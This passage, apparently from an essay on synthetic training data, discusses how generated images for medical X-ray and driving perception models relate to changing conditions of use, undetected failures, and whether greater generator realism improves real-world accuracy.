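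### Changing conditions of use

The harm objective depends on *U*, the cases the system will meet, which change over time. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating an illness earlier, when its signs are fainter. A city may allow a new kind of electric scooter. A generator tuned to last year's conditions could then emphasize the wrong cases.

Any perception system has this problem, whether or not it was trained on generated images. A generator may help, because a developer with a few real pictures of the new scooter could insert it into many existing scenes instead of waiting for cars to record it in similar ones. A loop like the one in DriveDreamer-RSI could also take its targets from failures in recent drives instead of a fixed validation set.

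But such a loop can only respond to failures that somebody detects. If a model misses a small pneumothorax and no doctor diagnoses it, the case is recorded as healthy. The developer therefore needs to check a random sample of cases where the model reported nothing, as well as the known mistakes.

### Could better realism settle the matter?

If generators become good enough, the difference between resemblance and usefulness might stop mattering. If generated images and their labels followed exactly the same distribution as real ones, a new generated X-ray would be as useful as a new real one. Some results already suggest this is possible. Eckardt and colleagues replaced all their real bone marrow images with generated ones and lost little performance in two of their three tasks. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained entirely on generated images matched or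 nearly matched those trained on real ones.

Their own experiment shows that progress in realism doesn't always bring this closer. They compared 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. The newer ones made better-looking images and followed prompts more closely. But when the prompts were only the names of 200 everyday classes, classifiers trained on the newer generators' images tended to do worse on real photographs. The newer images kept to a narrow, attractive style and covered less of the variety in real photographs.

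Detailed prompts improved the results. But a language model wrote those prompts by describing the real training images, so a developer without real images couldn't use this method. The generators were also general-purpose models built to please users, and one trained to match a hospital's scans may not show the same decline.

A defender of realism could fairly reply that these newer generators aren't more realistic in the sense that matters, because a realistic set of images has to be as varied as a real one. If generated images become more varied and their labels become accurate, resemblance to real images should track validation error more closely.

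Reducing harm in use would still be a separate objective. Like the real collection, a perfect imitation of the Boston X-rays would contain few Asian patients and only as many faint pneumothoraces as that hospital happened to record. A developer who generates more of either to prevent particular mistakes makes the set less like the real sample. Even if a perfect generator made each of those images accurate, the developer would still have to find out from real patients which mistakes the model makes and which do the most harm.
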